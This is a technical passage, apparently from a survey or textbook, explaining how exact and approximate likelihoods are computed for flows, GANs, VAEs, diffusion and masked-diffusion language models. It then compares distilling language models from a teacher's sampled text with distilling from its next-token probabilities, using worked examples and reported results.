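Statisticians named this distinction long before neural generators existed. Diggle and Gratton (1984) call a model "prescribed" if it is a formula for the distribution of the data, and "implicit" if it is a random mechanism that produces the data. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) applied these terms to neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) used "explicit" for models that define a density. Some of these explicit models have a formula that takes too long to compute, so they may have no evaluator in the 1994 sense. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Malik, 2018) adds that the categories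 overlap, because some models have both a formula and a simple way to sample.

Image models usually treat pixel brightness as a continuous number, so they compute a probability density. The probability of a small region is roughly the density times the region's size. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers first add random noise between 0 and 1 to each number. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that the average log-density of the noisy images is never higher than the average log-probability the same model gives the original images.

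### Exact probabilities: autoregressive models and flows

An autoregressive model computes exact probabilities through the chain rule. Computing the probability of an existing text is often faster than sampling a new one, because the network can process all positions of the existing text at once. During sampling, each token must be chosen before the network can compute the distribution for the next. Goodfellow reports that WaveNet, an early autoregressive model of sound, needed two minutes to generate one second of audio.

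A *normalising flow* draws a random input $z$ from a simple distribution and applies an invertible function $f$ to get the output $x$. To find the density at $x$, we run the function backwards to find $z$, look up the density there, and correct for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around it. In one dimension,

$$p_x(x)=p_z\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)\cdot\left|\frac{d f^{-1}(x)}{dx}\right|$$

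Suppose $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1, and $x=z^2$. The output 0.04 comes from $z=0.2$. The inverse function $\sqrt{x}$ has slope $1/(2\cdot0.2)=2.5$ at 0.04, so the density of $x$ there is 2.5. We can check this with a small interval. The input falls between 0.20 and 0.21 with probability 0.01, and the output then falls between 0.04 and 0.0441. Dividing 0.01 by the width 0.0041 gives about 2.44, which is close to 2.5.

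With many dimensions, the slope becomes the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, which measures how the inverse function changes volumes. Designers choose layers that make this determinant quick to compute. One kind of layer splits its input into two halves $a$ and $b$, keeps $a$, and replaces $b$ with $b+t(a)$, where $t$ can be any neural network. Subtracting $t(a)$ undoes the layer, and volumes don't change. Computing exact probabilities this way requires every layer to be invertible and $z$ to have as many numbers as $x$.

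### Adversarial networks: no direct probability

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a random input $z$ into an output such as an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the generator to make that harder. Sampling takes a single run of the generator, but neither network computes the probability density of an output.

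The discriminator comes closest. As Tewari explains, the best possible discriminator returns

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{generator}}(x)}$$

If a GAN's optimal discriminator returns 0.8 for an image $x$, the real density at $x$ is four times the generator's, but we still don't know either density. For a perfect generator, the optimal discriminator returns 1/2 for every image, however probable the image is.

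The formula for flows doesn't apply either, because a GAN's generator need not be invertible. If $z$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $x=z^2$, both 0.2 and −0.2 map to 0.04, so we have to add up their contributions to get the density there. A deep network may map many inputs to the same output, and there is no general efficient way to find them all.

Another problem arises when the input has fewer numbers than the output. A generator that turns 50 random numbers into 784 pixels can only reach a thin surface in the space of all images. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) points out that the density at any particular image can then be infinite or exactly zero.

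They deal with this by adding a little random noise to every pixel the generator produces. The density at an image $x$ is then an average over all inputs $z$ of the density with which the noise turns the generator's output into $x$. The simplest way to estimate this average is to try many random inputs. This is a form of kernel density estimation, which Diggle and Gratton had recommended for implicit models in 1984. It fails for images, because practically no random input produces an image close enough to $x$. In one comparison that Theis and colleagues report, on images of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats with this method and a simple clustering model scored 313. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

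Wu and colleagues instead use *annealed importance sampling*, which moves random inputs through thousands of intermediate distributions towards inputs that produce something like $x$. At each stage it estimates a ratio between neighbouring distributions, and the product of these ratios estimates the density, much as in the algorithm for counting perfect matchings.

To check their estimates, Wu and colleagues use images from the model itself, for which they know the input $z$. Running the procedure backwards from this input tends to give an estimate that is too high, while running it forwards tends to give one that is too low. For their larger GAN, the two estimates differed by about 10 nats. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) later used the same method. The method requires the generator network, so someone who only has a GAN's images can't use it.

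Other researchers have changed the design of the GAN. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) derives a lower bound on the likelihood for one kind of GAN. *Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) uses a normalising flow as the generator and trains it against a discriminator, so the resulting GAN can compute exact densities.

So calling a model such as a GAN "implicit" describes how someone specified it, and doesn't prove that it has no evaluator. For the OR circuits there is such a proof, under an assumption about #P.

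### Variational autoencoders: a lower bound

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, also starts from a random hidden input $z$. A network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over outputs, and the model draws $x$ from it. There is an explicit formula for the density,

$$p(x)=\int p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,dz$$

but the integral covers every possible hidden input, and there is usually no practical way to compute it.

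A small example shows how a lower bound avoids the integral. Suppose the hidden input is a fair coin flip, and the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The probability of "yes" is the average, 0.5. If we average the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, we get the logarithm of 0.3. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so 0.3 is a lower bound on the true probability, 0.5.

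A VAE improves this bound with a second network, the encoder, which looks at the output and guesses which hidden inputs led to it. If $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's guess, then

$$\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(z)\,p(x\mid z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

We can estimate the first term, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), by drawing hidden inputs from the encoder. The second term is the gap between the bound and the true value. After a "yes", the coin was heads with probability 0.9. An encoder that returns 0.9 makes the gap zero and the bound exactly 0.5, while one that returns 0.5 gives the bound of 0.3.

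For a real VAE, nobody knows the correct guess, so the size of the gap is also unknown, but it can be large. Wu and colleagues tested their larger VAE on new images of handwritten digits. A tighter version of the bound, computed from 200,000 hidden inputs per image, gave 826 nats, while annealed importance sampling gave 991. Annealed importance sampling also tends to underestimate, so the true value is probably at least 991 nats.

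### Image diffusion: following the noise backwards

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, researchers add random noise to images in varying amounts, and a network learns to estimate the clean image, or equivalently the noise. To sample, we start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little of it at a time, often in a hundred or more steps.

In a diffusion model, every intermediate noisy image is a hidden variable, so computing a probability again requires integrating over all of them. Diffusion models have an ELBO like a VAE's, with a fixed process of adding noise in place of the learned encoder.

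A second method gives a tighter estimate. The random process that removes noise has a deterministic counterpart, the *probability-flow ODE*. This ordinary differential equation assigns each noisy image a velocity, so that every starting point of pure noise follows a fixed path to an image. This makes the model a normalising flow with infinitely many tiny layers. If time runs from 0 at the image to 1 at pure noise, and $h$ is the velocity, then

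$$\log p(z_0)=\log p(z_1)+\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot h(z_t,t)\,dt$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot h$ measures how fast neighbouring points move apart. In one dimension, if the distances between points double on the way from images to noise, the density at the image end is twice the density at the noise end, and the integral adds $\ln 2$ to the log-density.

In practice, the result is an estimate, because a computer follows the path in finite steps and usually estimates the divergence by random sampling. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reported in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), computing a likelihood took 204 to 274 network evaluations, compared with 125 to 239 for drawing a sample. The density also describes the output of the deterministic sampler. The random sampler's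 output would have the same distribution if the network were perfect, but with a learned network it may differ.

### Good samples and good likelihoods

Theis and colleagues show that a model of high-dimensional data can generate good samples but assign bad probabilities, or the reverse. A perfect model would do both perfectly, but an imperfect model's samples are not a reliable guide to its probabilities.

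Take a very good image model $p$ and a source of pure noise $q$, and build a generator that uses $p$ one time in 100 and $q$ otherwise. Its samples are useless 99% of the time, but its density at any image $x$ satisfies

$$\log\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big)\ge\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The mixture therefore loses at most 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits, per image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers ($32\times32$ pixels with three colour values each), so the loss is about 0.002 bits per number. Researchers usually report this score to two decimal places, so a loss this small wouldn't show. Yet the total variation distance between the mixture and the good model is nearly 0.99.

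The mixture is also nearly as useful as $p$ for completing images, and fails only when it has to generate a whole image from scratch. Pure noise has practically no chance of producing the top half of a real photograph, so when the mixture is given that half, it fills in the bottom half almost exactly as $p$ would.

For the opposite case, Theis and colleagues describe a model that stores many training images and outputs them with added noise too faint to see. Its images are convincing, but it gives new real images a very low density.

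Early experiments found large differences in trained networks too. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a VAE scored 991 nats and a GAN with the same decoder architecture scored 627. A smaller GAN scored only 329, although Wu and colleagues could see no difference in quality between its digits and the larger GAN's. The larger GAN clearly produced digits in the wrong proportions, since 37 of 100 samples were 1s and only one was a 2. But getting a digit's proportion wrong by a factor of ten lowers the score by at most 2.3 nats, so this explains very little of the 364-nat gap to the VAE.

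Grover and colleagues trained the same flow in three ways: to maximise likelihood, to fool a discriminator, and to do both. They measured sample quality with the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises clear and varied objects. Adversarial training improved the samples but gave an exact likelihood of 8.53 bits per number, compared with 3.54 for the model trained on likelihood. A model that gave all 256 brightness values the same probability would need only 8. Kernel density estimation missed most of the difference between the two trained models, giving 8.28 bits for the adversarial one and 7.82 for the other.

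These experiments are about ten years old and used small models, but newer diffusion models show the same tension. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse image quality. Esfandiari and colleagues compared EDM, a diffusion model built for image quality, with VDM, one built for likelihood. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better samples.

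They then combined the two without retraining either. EDM removes the heavy noise, which sets the overall structure of the image, and VDM removes the last faint noise. Likelihood depends strongly on fine pixel statistics that people hardly notice, so the combination produces good samples and good likelihoods.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Bits per number (lower is better) | Sample quality |
|---|---|---|
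| Flow trained for likelihood (Grover and colleagues) | 3.54 | Inception score 2.92 |
| Same flow, adversarial training | 8.53 | Inception score 5.76 |
| Same flow, both objectives | 4.21 | Inception score 3.90 |
| EDM (Esfandiari and colleagues) | 3.21 | FID 2.02 |
| VDM | 2.64 | FID 9.37 |
| EDM and VDM combined | 2.63 | FID 2.01 |

EDM's likelihood is worse than VDM's by 0.57 bits per number, or about 1,750 bits per image, but its samples are much better. The combined model shows that this trade-off comes from how researchers train and run the models and isn't inherent to generative modelling.

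### Language models that fill in masks

Most language models are autoregressive. Masked diffusion models instead start with a row of masked positions, and a network predicts the token at every masked position from any visible tokens. The sampler fills in one or more positions, runs the network again, and repeats until no masks remain.

The probability of a text depends on how the sampler reveals the masked tokens. Suppose a network has learned the two-bit distribution in which 00 and 11 each have probability 1/2. When both bits are masked, the network gives each bit a probability of 1/2 of being 0. If the sampler reveals one bit and then the other, the second matches the first, so 00 has probability 1/2. If it reveals both at once, it draws them independently, so 00 has probability 1/4.

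The order matters as well, because a learned network's predictions may be inconsistent. Suppose a two-word text has probability 0.4 if the sampler reveals the left word first and 0.1 if it reveals the right word first. A sampler that chooses the order at random produces the text with probability 0.25. For 20 tokens there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, even if the sampler reveals only one token at a time, so summing over all of them is infeasible.

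Researchers therefore usually report an ELBO. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives a simple method for computing it, which masks each token with probability $t$, adds up the log-probabilities the network gives to the masked tokens, divides by $t$, and averages over random values of $t$ between 0 and 1. In the two-word example, the bound is $\sqrt{0.4\cdot0.1}=0.2$. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that people can easily misread such bounds when comparing them with the exact likelihoods of autoregressive models.

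In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) noticed that the sum has only one term for the samplers that leading masked diffusion models use. These samplers choose positions by a fixed rule, such as revealing the position where the network is most confident. They still draw the tokens at random, but only one order is possible for any given text. To compute the text's exact probability, we rerun the sampler with the text's own tokens in place of random ones and add up their log-probabilities. This takes as many network runs as generating the text. If the rule in the two-word example always starts on the left, the exact probability is 0.4.

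Turok and colleagues report perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On a collection of web text, the masked diffusion model MDLM had a perplexity of at most 22.98 by the bound and 21.86 by the exact method, compared with 17.54 for a similar autoregressive model. The estimate of how much more computation a masked diffusion model needs to match an autoregressive one fell from about 16 times to 9 times.

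The exact method also measures a different distribution. The bound applies to a sampler with a random order, so part of the improvement may be because the fixed rule is a better way to generate. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the exact method and notes that researchers still know little about how far the bound is from the true value.

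### Answers after hidden reasoning

Reasoning models are autoregressive, so anyone with the model's parameters can compute the exact probability of a chain of reasoning together with the answer after it. The answer alone is harder. Its probability is a sum over every reasoning text $r$ that the model could have written first:

$$P(\text{answer})=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer}\mid r)$$

Suppose a model has only three possible reasoning texts for a question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gives the answer "12" after them with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. The probability of "12" is then $0.54+0.06+0.05=0.65$. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to sum over in this way.

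A reasoning text is like a setting of the hidden bits in an OR circuit, except that some texts are more likely than others, and a text may make an answer likely without determining it.

Answer probabilities can therefore be just as hard to compute in the worst case. A model could write random bits as its reasoning and then answer with the outputs of OR gates applied to those bits. By the #P-hardness proof for OR circuits, some of the totals would be hard to compute even though every term in the sum would be easy.

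But a sum with a huge number of terms isn't necessarily hard to compute, as the parity circuits show. If a reasoning model gives the same answer almost regardless of how it reasons, a few sampled reasoning texts are enough to show that the answer's probability is close to 1.

In general, the model's owner can estimate the probability of an answer by sampling reasoning texts and averaging the answer's probability after each. In the example with three texts, sampling answers and counting how often "12" appears takes about 2.3 times as many runs for the same accuracy. Someone who sees only the answers can estimate the probability only by counting.

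Averaging works poorly for a long answer that only rare reasoning texts lead to. Suppose the model gives a particular proof only after one reasoning text in a million. A thousand sampled texts will almost certainly include none of these, and the estimate will be far too low. Large overestimates are rare. Because the estimate is right on average and never negative, it is 100 or more times the true probability at most 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues use the same fact to interpret their estimates for GANs.

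A better method, similar to a VAE's encoder, could use a second model that is given the answer and generates reasoning texts that might have led to it. For each text $r$, we would multiply $P(r)$ by $P(\text{answer}\mid r)$, divide by the probability that the second model generates $r$, and average the results. The estimate is right on average if the second model can generate every text that could lead to the answer, but it is efficient only if the generated texts resemble the reasoning that usually comes before that answer.

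## Distilling a language model from its probabilities or from its text

Developers often train a small language model to imitate a large one, because the small one costs less to run. This is called distillation, and the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The student can learn from text the teacher has written, which requires only sample access, or it can match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which requires probability access. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) credits matching next-token probabilities to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), and training on the teacher's whole outputs to Kim and Rush (2016).

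### Two losses with the same best student

After a given beginning, let $t(a)$ be the teacher's probability for the next token $a$, and $p(a)$ the student's. Someone who can read the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimise the KL divergence

$$\ell_{\text{prob}}=\sum_a t(a)\,\log_2\frac{t(a)}{p(a)}$$

Someone who has only text sees a single token $a^*$ drawn from $t$, and trains the student to make that token likely:

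$$\ell_{\text{text}}=-\log_2 p(a^*)$$

The second loss, averaged over the teacher's draws, equals the first plus the entropy of $t$. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so the two losses are equivalent objectives, as Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*. The same holds for whole texts. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) derives ordinary training on teacher text from the KL divergence between distributions over complete outputs.

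Suppose there are only three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.123 bits and the teacher's entropy is 1.157 bits, so the average text loss is their sum, 1.280 bits.

A network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes the logits by following the gradient of the loss. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the loss uses natural logarithms, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the target probability. With the full distribution, the targets are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others.

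| What the student receives | Gradient for token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 1 (70% of the time) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Token 2 (20%) | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Token 3 (10%) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

Training raises a logit when its gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Weighting the last three rows by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives exactly the first row, so the gradient from a sampled token is right on average, but the gradient from a single sample can have the wrong sign. If the teacher writes token 3, training lowers the student's probability for token 1, even though that probability is already too low.

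The average squared distance between the sampled gradient and the full one is

$$1-\sum_a t(a)^2=1-(0.49+0.04+0.01)=0.46$$

The typical error is therefore about 0.68, while the full gradient has length 0.24. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient's length would take about 770 draws after the same beginning. A long beginning seldom appears twice in real training, so training has to average over different beginnings and rely on the network to generalize from what they have in common.

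This noise doesn't fade as the student improves. When the student already matches the teacher, the gradient computed from the probabilities is zero, but the gradient computed from a sampled token still has the same variance of 0.46. If the teacher instead gives one token 98% and the other two 1% each, the variance is only 0.04, and a sampled token is almost as good as the full distribution.

### What the noise costs

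In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) compare training a student on actual labels with training it on an ideal teacher's predictions. These predictions equal the labels' true averages, so the labels act like samples from the teacher. For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, both kinds of training provably end at the same parameters. After many steps, the student trained on predictions is typically closer to those parameters, and its advantage grows with the variance of the labels.

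They then tested this on language, with GPT-2 medium as the teacher and GPT-2 small as the student. They sorted web text into subsets according to how uncertain a model was about the next token. On each subset, they trained one student on the text alone and another on the teacher's probabilities for the same text. The student trained on probabilities reached a given validation loss in fewer steps on every subset, and the reduction was largest on the most uncertain text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) likewise finds that distillation helps most on tokens that are hard to predict. In image classification, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that replacing a teacher's probabilities with single labels reduces the benefit of distillation, especially when there is little data.

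Anshumann and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the gain comes from learning faster. They trained students with 300 million parameters on web text, with or without the probabilities of a teacher ten times as large. After 10 billion tokens, the loss was 2.75 nats per token with the teacher and 2.81 without. After 100 billion tokens, it was 2.48 for both, though the distilled student still scored 46.2 on a set of language tasks, compared with 45.0 for the student trained without the teacher.

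In both language experiments, the students that weren't given a teacher's probabilities learned from human text. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of less noise with the effect of a target that differs from human text wherever the teacher is wrong.

### Storing part of the distribution

Running the teacher alongside the student takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to run it once and store its probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing all of them for a trillion tokens, with the vocabulary of the Llama 3 models, would take 128 petabytes. The obvious way to save space is to keep only the largest few probabilities for each token.

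In the three-token example, keeping the top two means storing 0.7 and 0.2 and treating the third probability as 0. The stored targets add up to 0.9, so the gradient for each logit is 0.9 times the student's probability minus the stored target. For a student that matches the teacher exactly, this gives −0.07, −0.02 and 0.09 instead of three zeros. Training therefore moves the student away from the teacher, towards probabilities of 0.78, 0.22 and 0. When evaluating text from the teacher, a student with those probabilities would assign probability 0 to one token in ten, so its KL divergence from the teacher would be infinite.

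Anshumann and colleagues instead draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and store how often each one came up. Ten draws might give counts of 7, 3 and 0, so the estimate for the third token is wrong here too. But the errors differ from one position to the next and average out to zero, so the gradient is unbiased. Training on the teacher's own text is the same method with a single draw per position, and using $N$ draws divides the variance by $N$. They use 50 draws, which yield about 12 different tokens per position. Storing each of those in three bytes takes about 36 terabytes for a trillion tokens of text.

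The results for the 300-million-parameter student after 10 billion tokens show how much the choice matters. The last column compares each method's gradient with the gradient from the full distribution.

| Stored for each position | Loss (nats per token) | Angle from the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the web text | 2.81 | – |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 58° |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 48° |
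| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 30° |
| About 12 randomly drawn tokens | 2.75 | 4° |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0° |

The student trained with the top 12 tokens assigned probabilities to web text less accurately than one with no teacher, and it was overconfident. When a well-calibrated model gives tokens a probability of 70%, they are right 70% of the time. The top-12 student's average calibration error was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random draws.

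A larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, gave the same ranking by loss: 2.50 for the top 12 tokens, 2.37 for text alone and 2.35 for random draws. The top-12 student scored higher than the text-only one on language tasks, 56.6 to 55.6, even though its probabilities were worse.

### Text and probabilities from the same teacher

Wang and colleagues held the teacher fixed and compared students trained on its sampled tokens, on its full distributions, or with a mixture of the two losses. The table gives average benchmark scores, with the best version of the mixture in the last column.

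| Teacher and student (parameters) | Sampled tokens | Probabilities | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion to 1 billion, general reasoning | 16.42 | 23.25 | 26.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion to 3 billion, general reasoning | 52.45 | 51.87 | 55.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion to 1.5 billion, mathematics | 52.41 | 53.46 | 55.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion to 1.3 billion, programming | 44.66 | 46.76 | 47.89 |

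The gap in the first row is large because the student trained on sampled tokens did no better than guessing. It got 22.5% on MMLU, where each question has four choices and guessing gets 25%. The other three gaps are about two points or less, and in one of them the student trained on text scored higher.

It is surprising that the mixture scores better, because the full distribution contains all the information that a sampled token does. Wang and colleagues found that adding the text loss made the student's probabilities fit the teacher's worse. They attribute the better scores to lower *exposure bias*, the mismatch that arises because the student continues the teacher's text during training but its own text, mistakes included, in use. A small slip does lasting damage in some places, such as writing a minus for a plus in a calculation, but hardly matters in others, such as choosing between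 "excellent" and "great". Training on sampled tokens produced more sharply peaked predictions, which helps where slips do damage, while training on probabilities preserves variety where they hardly matter.

If this explanation is right, the mixture made the student better at generating text but worse at computing probabilities. Benchmarks score what a student writes, so they can't show which kind of training gives better probabilities.

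The choice of loss made almost no difference in *SelfCue* (2026), which describes a model that writes reports on three-dimensional CT scans. Two students started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps, one on the teacher's text and the other on the teacher's next-token probabilities along reference reports. The student trained on text scored 0.010 and 0.002 higher on two measures of accuracy and 0.002 lower on a third.

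### Scoring the student's own text

*On-policy distillation* tackles exposure bias by training on what the student writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by an AI company, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer, and the software records the log-probability that the student gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the answer and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
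3. The teacher's log-probability minus the student's is the reward for that token.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely.

On average, this reduces the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the student to the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{p(a)}{t(a)}$$

In the three-token example, the student gives token 3 twice the teacher's probability, so writing it gets a reward of −1 bit. Writing token 1 gets a reward of 0.49 bits, because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The average reward over the student's draws is −0.13 bits. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scoring only the token the student wrote is the most common version. Other versions compare several likely tokens at each position, such as the top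 16 in *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026). Even when only one token is scored, the noise in these rewards disappears as the student approaches the teacher, since the two log-probabilities become equal for every token.

Each token's reward depends on the tokens before it. Thinking Machines gives the example of a student model that treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, because the preceding tokens had made it entirely predictable.

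All of this requires a teacher that returns probabilities for text it didn't write, which ordinary sample access doesn't provide. If the developer runs the teacher, scoring takes little compute, because it needs one pass over a finished answer and no generation. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training large models, a separate server can hold the teacher and send back the log-probabilities. If the two models split text into tokens differently, *Imprinting* (2026) has both score a standard tokenisation of the student's text. Otherwise, the comparison would reward the student for splitting the same words into more tokens, and less probable ones.

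### Results with on-policy distillation

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the best-known numbers. It compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on text generated by a teacher model. The test was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Training | AIME'24 | Graduate-level science questions | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
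| Teacher text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, while the teacher's probabilities give one for every token, which helps explain the tenfold saving. But the reinforcement-learning run had no teacher, and the 1,800 hours for distillation don't include the time spent training one. The table therefore shows that a good teacher is useful, but it doesn't show that the teacher's probabilities are more useful than its text.

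Thinking Machines came closer to that comparison. Its student scored 60% on AIME'24 after training on 400,000 texts from a 32-billion-parameter model. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines extrapolated from the earlier progress that reaching 70% by training on more texts would take about 2 million of them. That would use 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write the texts. The estimate assumes that progress wouldn't stall, and different models wrote the texts and scored the student's answers.

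Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. With the Qwen2.5 student from the earlier table, a fixed mixture of the text and probability losses beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% and took about a tenth of the time per step. On-policy training can also be unstable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that the plain method collapsed midway through training on logic puzzles and never caught up with the teacher. On AIME'24, the paper's modified version raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25%.

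A student can also learn a lot from a teacher's text alone. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on AIME'24. Qwen2.5 students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's writing. No matching students were trained on DeepSeek-R1's probabilities, so these scores don't show how much the probabilities would have added.

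Reverse KL has a drawback when the student will be used as an evaluator. In the first section's example, the teacher writes 00 or 11 with equal probability. A student that writes only 00 has a reverse KL divergence of only 1 bit, but its ordinary KL divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to 11. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes more generally that reverse KL puts little direct penalty on kinds of output the student never tries. Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect in ordinary training on stored web text. A student trained with reverse KL had a loss of 3.37 nats per token, compared with 2.75 for ordinary KL and 2.81 with no teacher.

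### A discriminator in place of the teacher's scores

*SODA* (2026) describes training on teacher text as the standard way to distil a closed model. On-policy training would instead need a signal that comes from the teacher's text but can be used to score what the current student writes, according to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) gets such a signal from a discriminator, as in a GAN. For each prompt, the discriminator scores the teacher's answer and the student's separately, and learns to score the teacher's higher. The student receives its own score as a reward and learns to raise it.

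We can work out what a perfect discriminator would compute. Suppose it sees an answer from each model without knowing which is which, and its score difference gives the log-odds of the correct assignment. For an answer $y$ to a fixed prompt, its score must then be

$$D(y)=\ln\frac{T(y)}{S(y)}+\text{constant}$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole answer. This is the reward from on-policy distillation, summed over the answer's tokens. The student's own probability is known, so adding its logarithm would also give the teacher's log-probability, up to the constant. In principle, then, samples are enough to recover the missing scores, but only if training can find a discriminator this good.

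Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts and the answers GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, gave to them. They compared their method with plain training on the same answers, and another model, GPT-4o, graded the results.

| Student | Before distillation | Plain text training | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
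| Llama, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The last two columns use the same teacher and data, so the gains of 0.5 to 1.6 points come from the method. The gains don't prove that the method copies the teacher more closely. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, so a perfect copy would have scored less than the 14-billion-parameter student. The plain text-trained student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher, despite its lower grades.

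The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. In a toy experiment with a teacher whose distribution had several peaks, the discriminator-trained student concentrated on the peaks it could reach, while the text-trained student spread its probability over all the outcomes. Such concentration, which also occurs with reverse KL, may suit a generator better than an evaluator.

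### A text-trained student is an evaluator

An autoregressive student can compute the probability it assigns to any text, whether it was trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on the teacher's text. Someone who trains a student only on the teacher's text has therefore learned an evaluator, in the 1994 terminology, from samples alone.

The hardness results for evaluators therefore apply to text-trained students. Under the noisy parity assumption, if the teacher produces noisy parity strings, no efficient training on its text can reliably bring the student's KL divergence down to 0.053 bits. Changing the loss or adding a discriminator doesn't help. A perfect discriminator for this teacher would reveal which last bit is more likely, so efficient training can't find one from samples either. An autoregressive student is both an evaluator and a generator, so it fails when either is hard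 to learn. It fails on Hidden Coin distributions, even though a generator can copy them by keeping its samples, and on signed messages, even though an evaluator for them is easy to learn.

Noise only slowed training in the earlier experiments, but it makes the noisy parity problem intractable. Probabilities can remove this obstacle, even if the learner can't choose any beginnings. After each 99-bit beginning that the teacher generates, it gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.9. The learner can read the parity from that probability without error, so each beginning yields a correct equation. About 120 of these equations are enough for Gaussian elimination to find the secret set. Drawing the last bit 50 times after each beginning would also work, since the majority is almost certainly correct.

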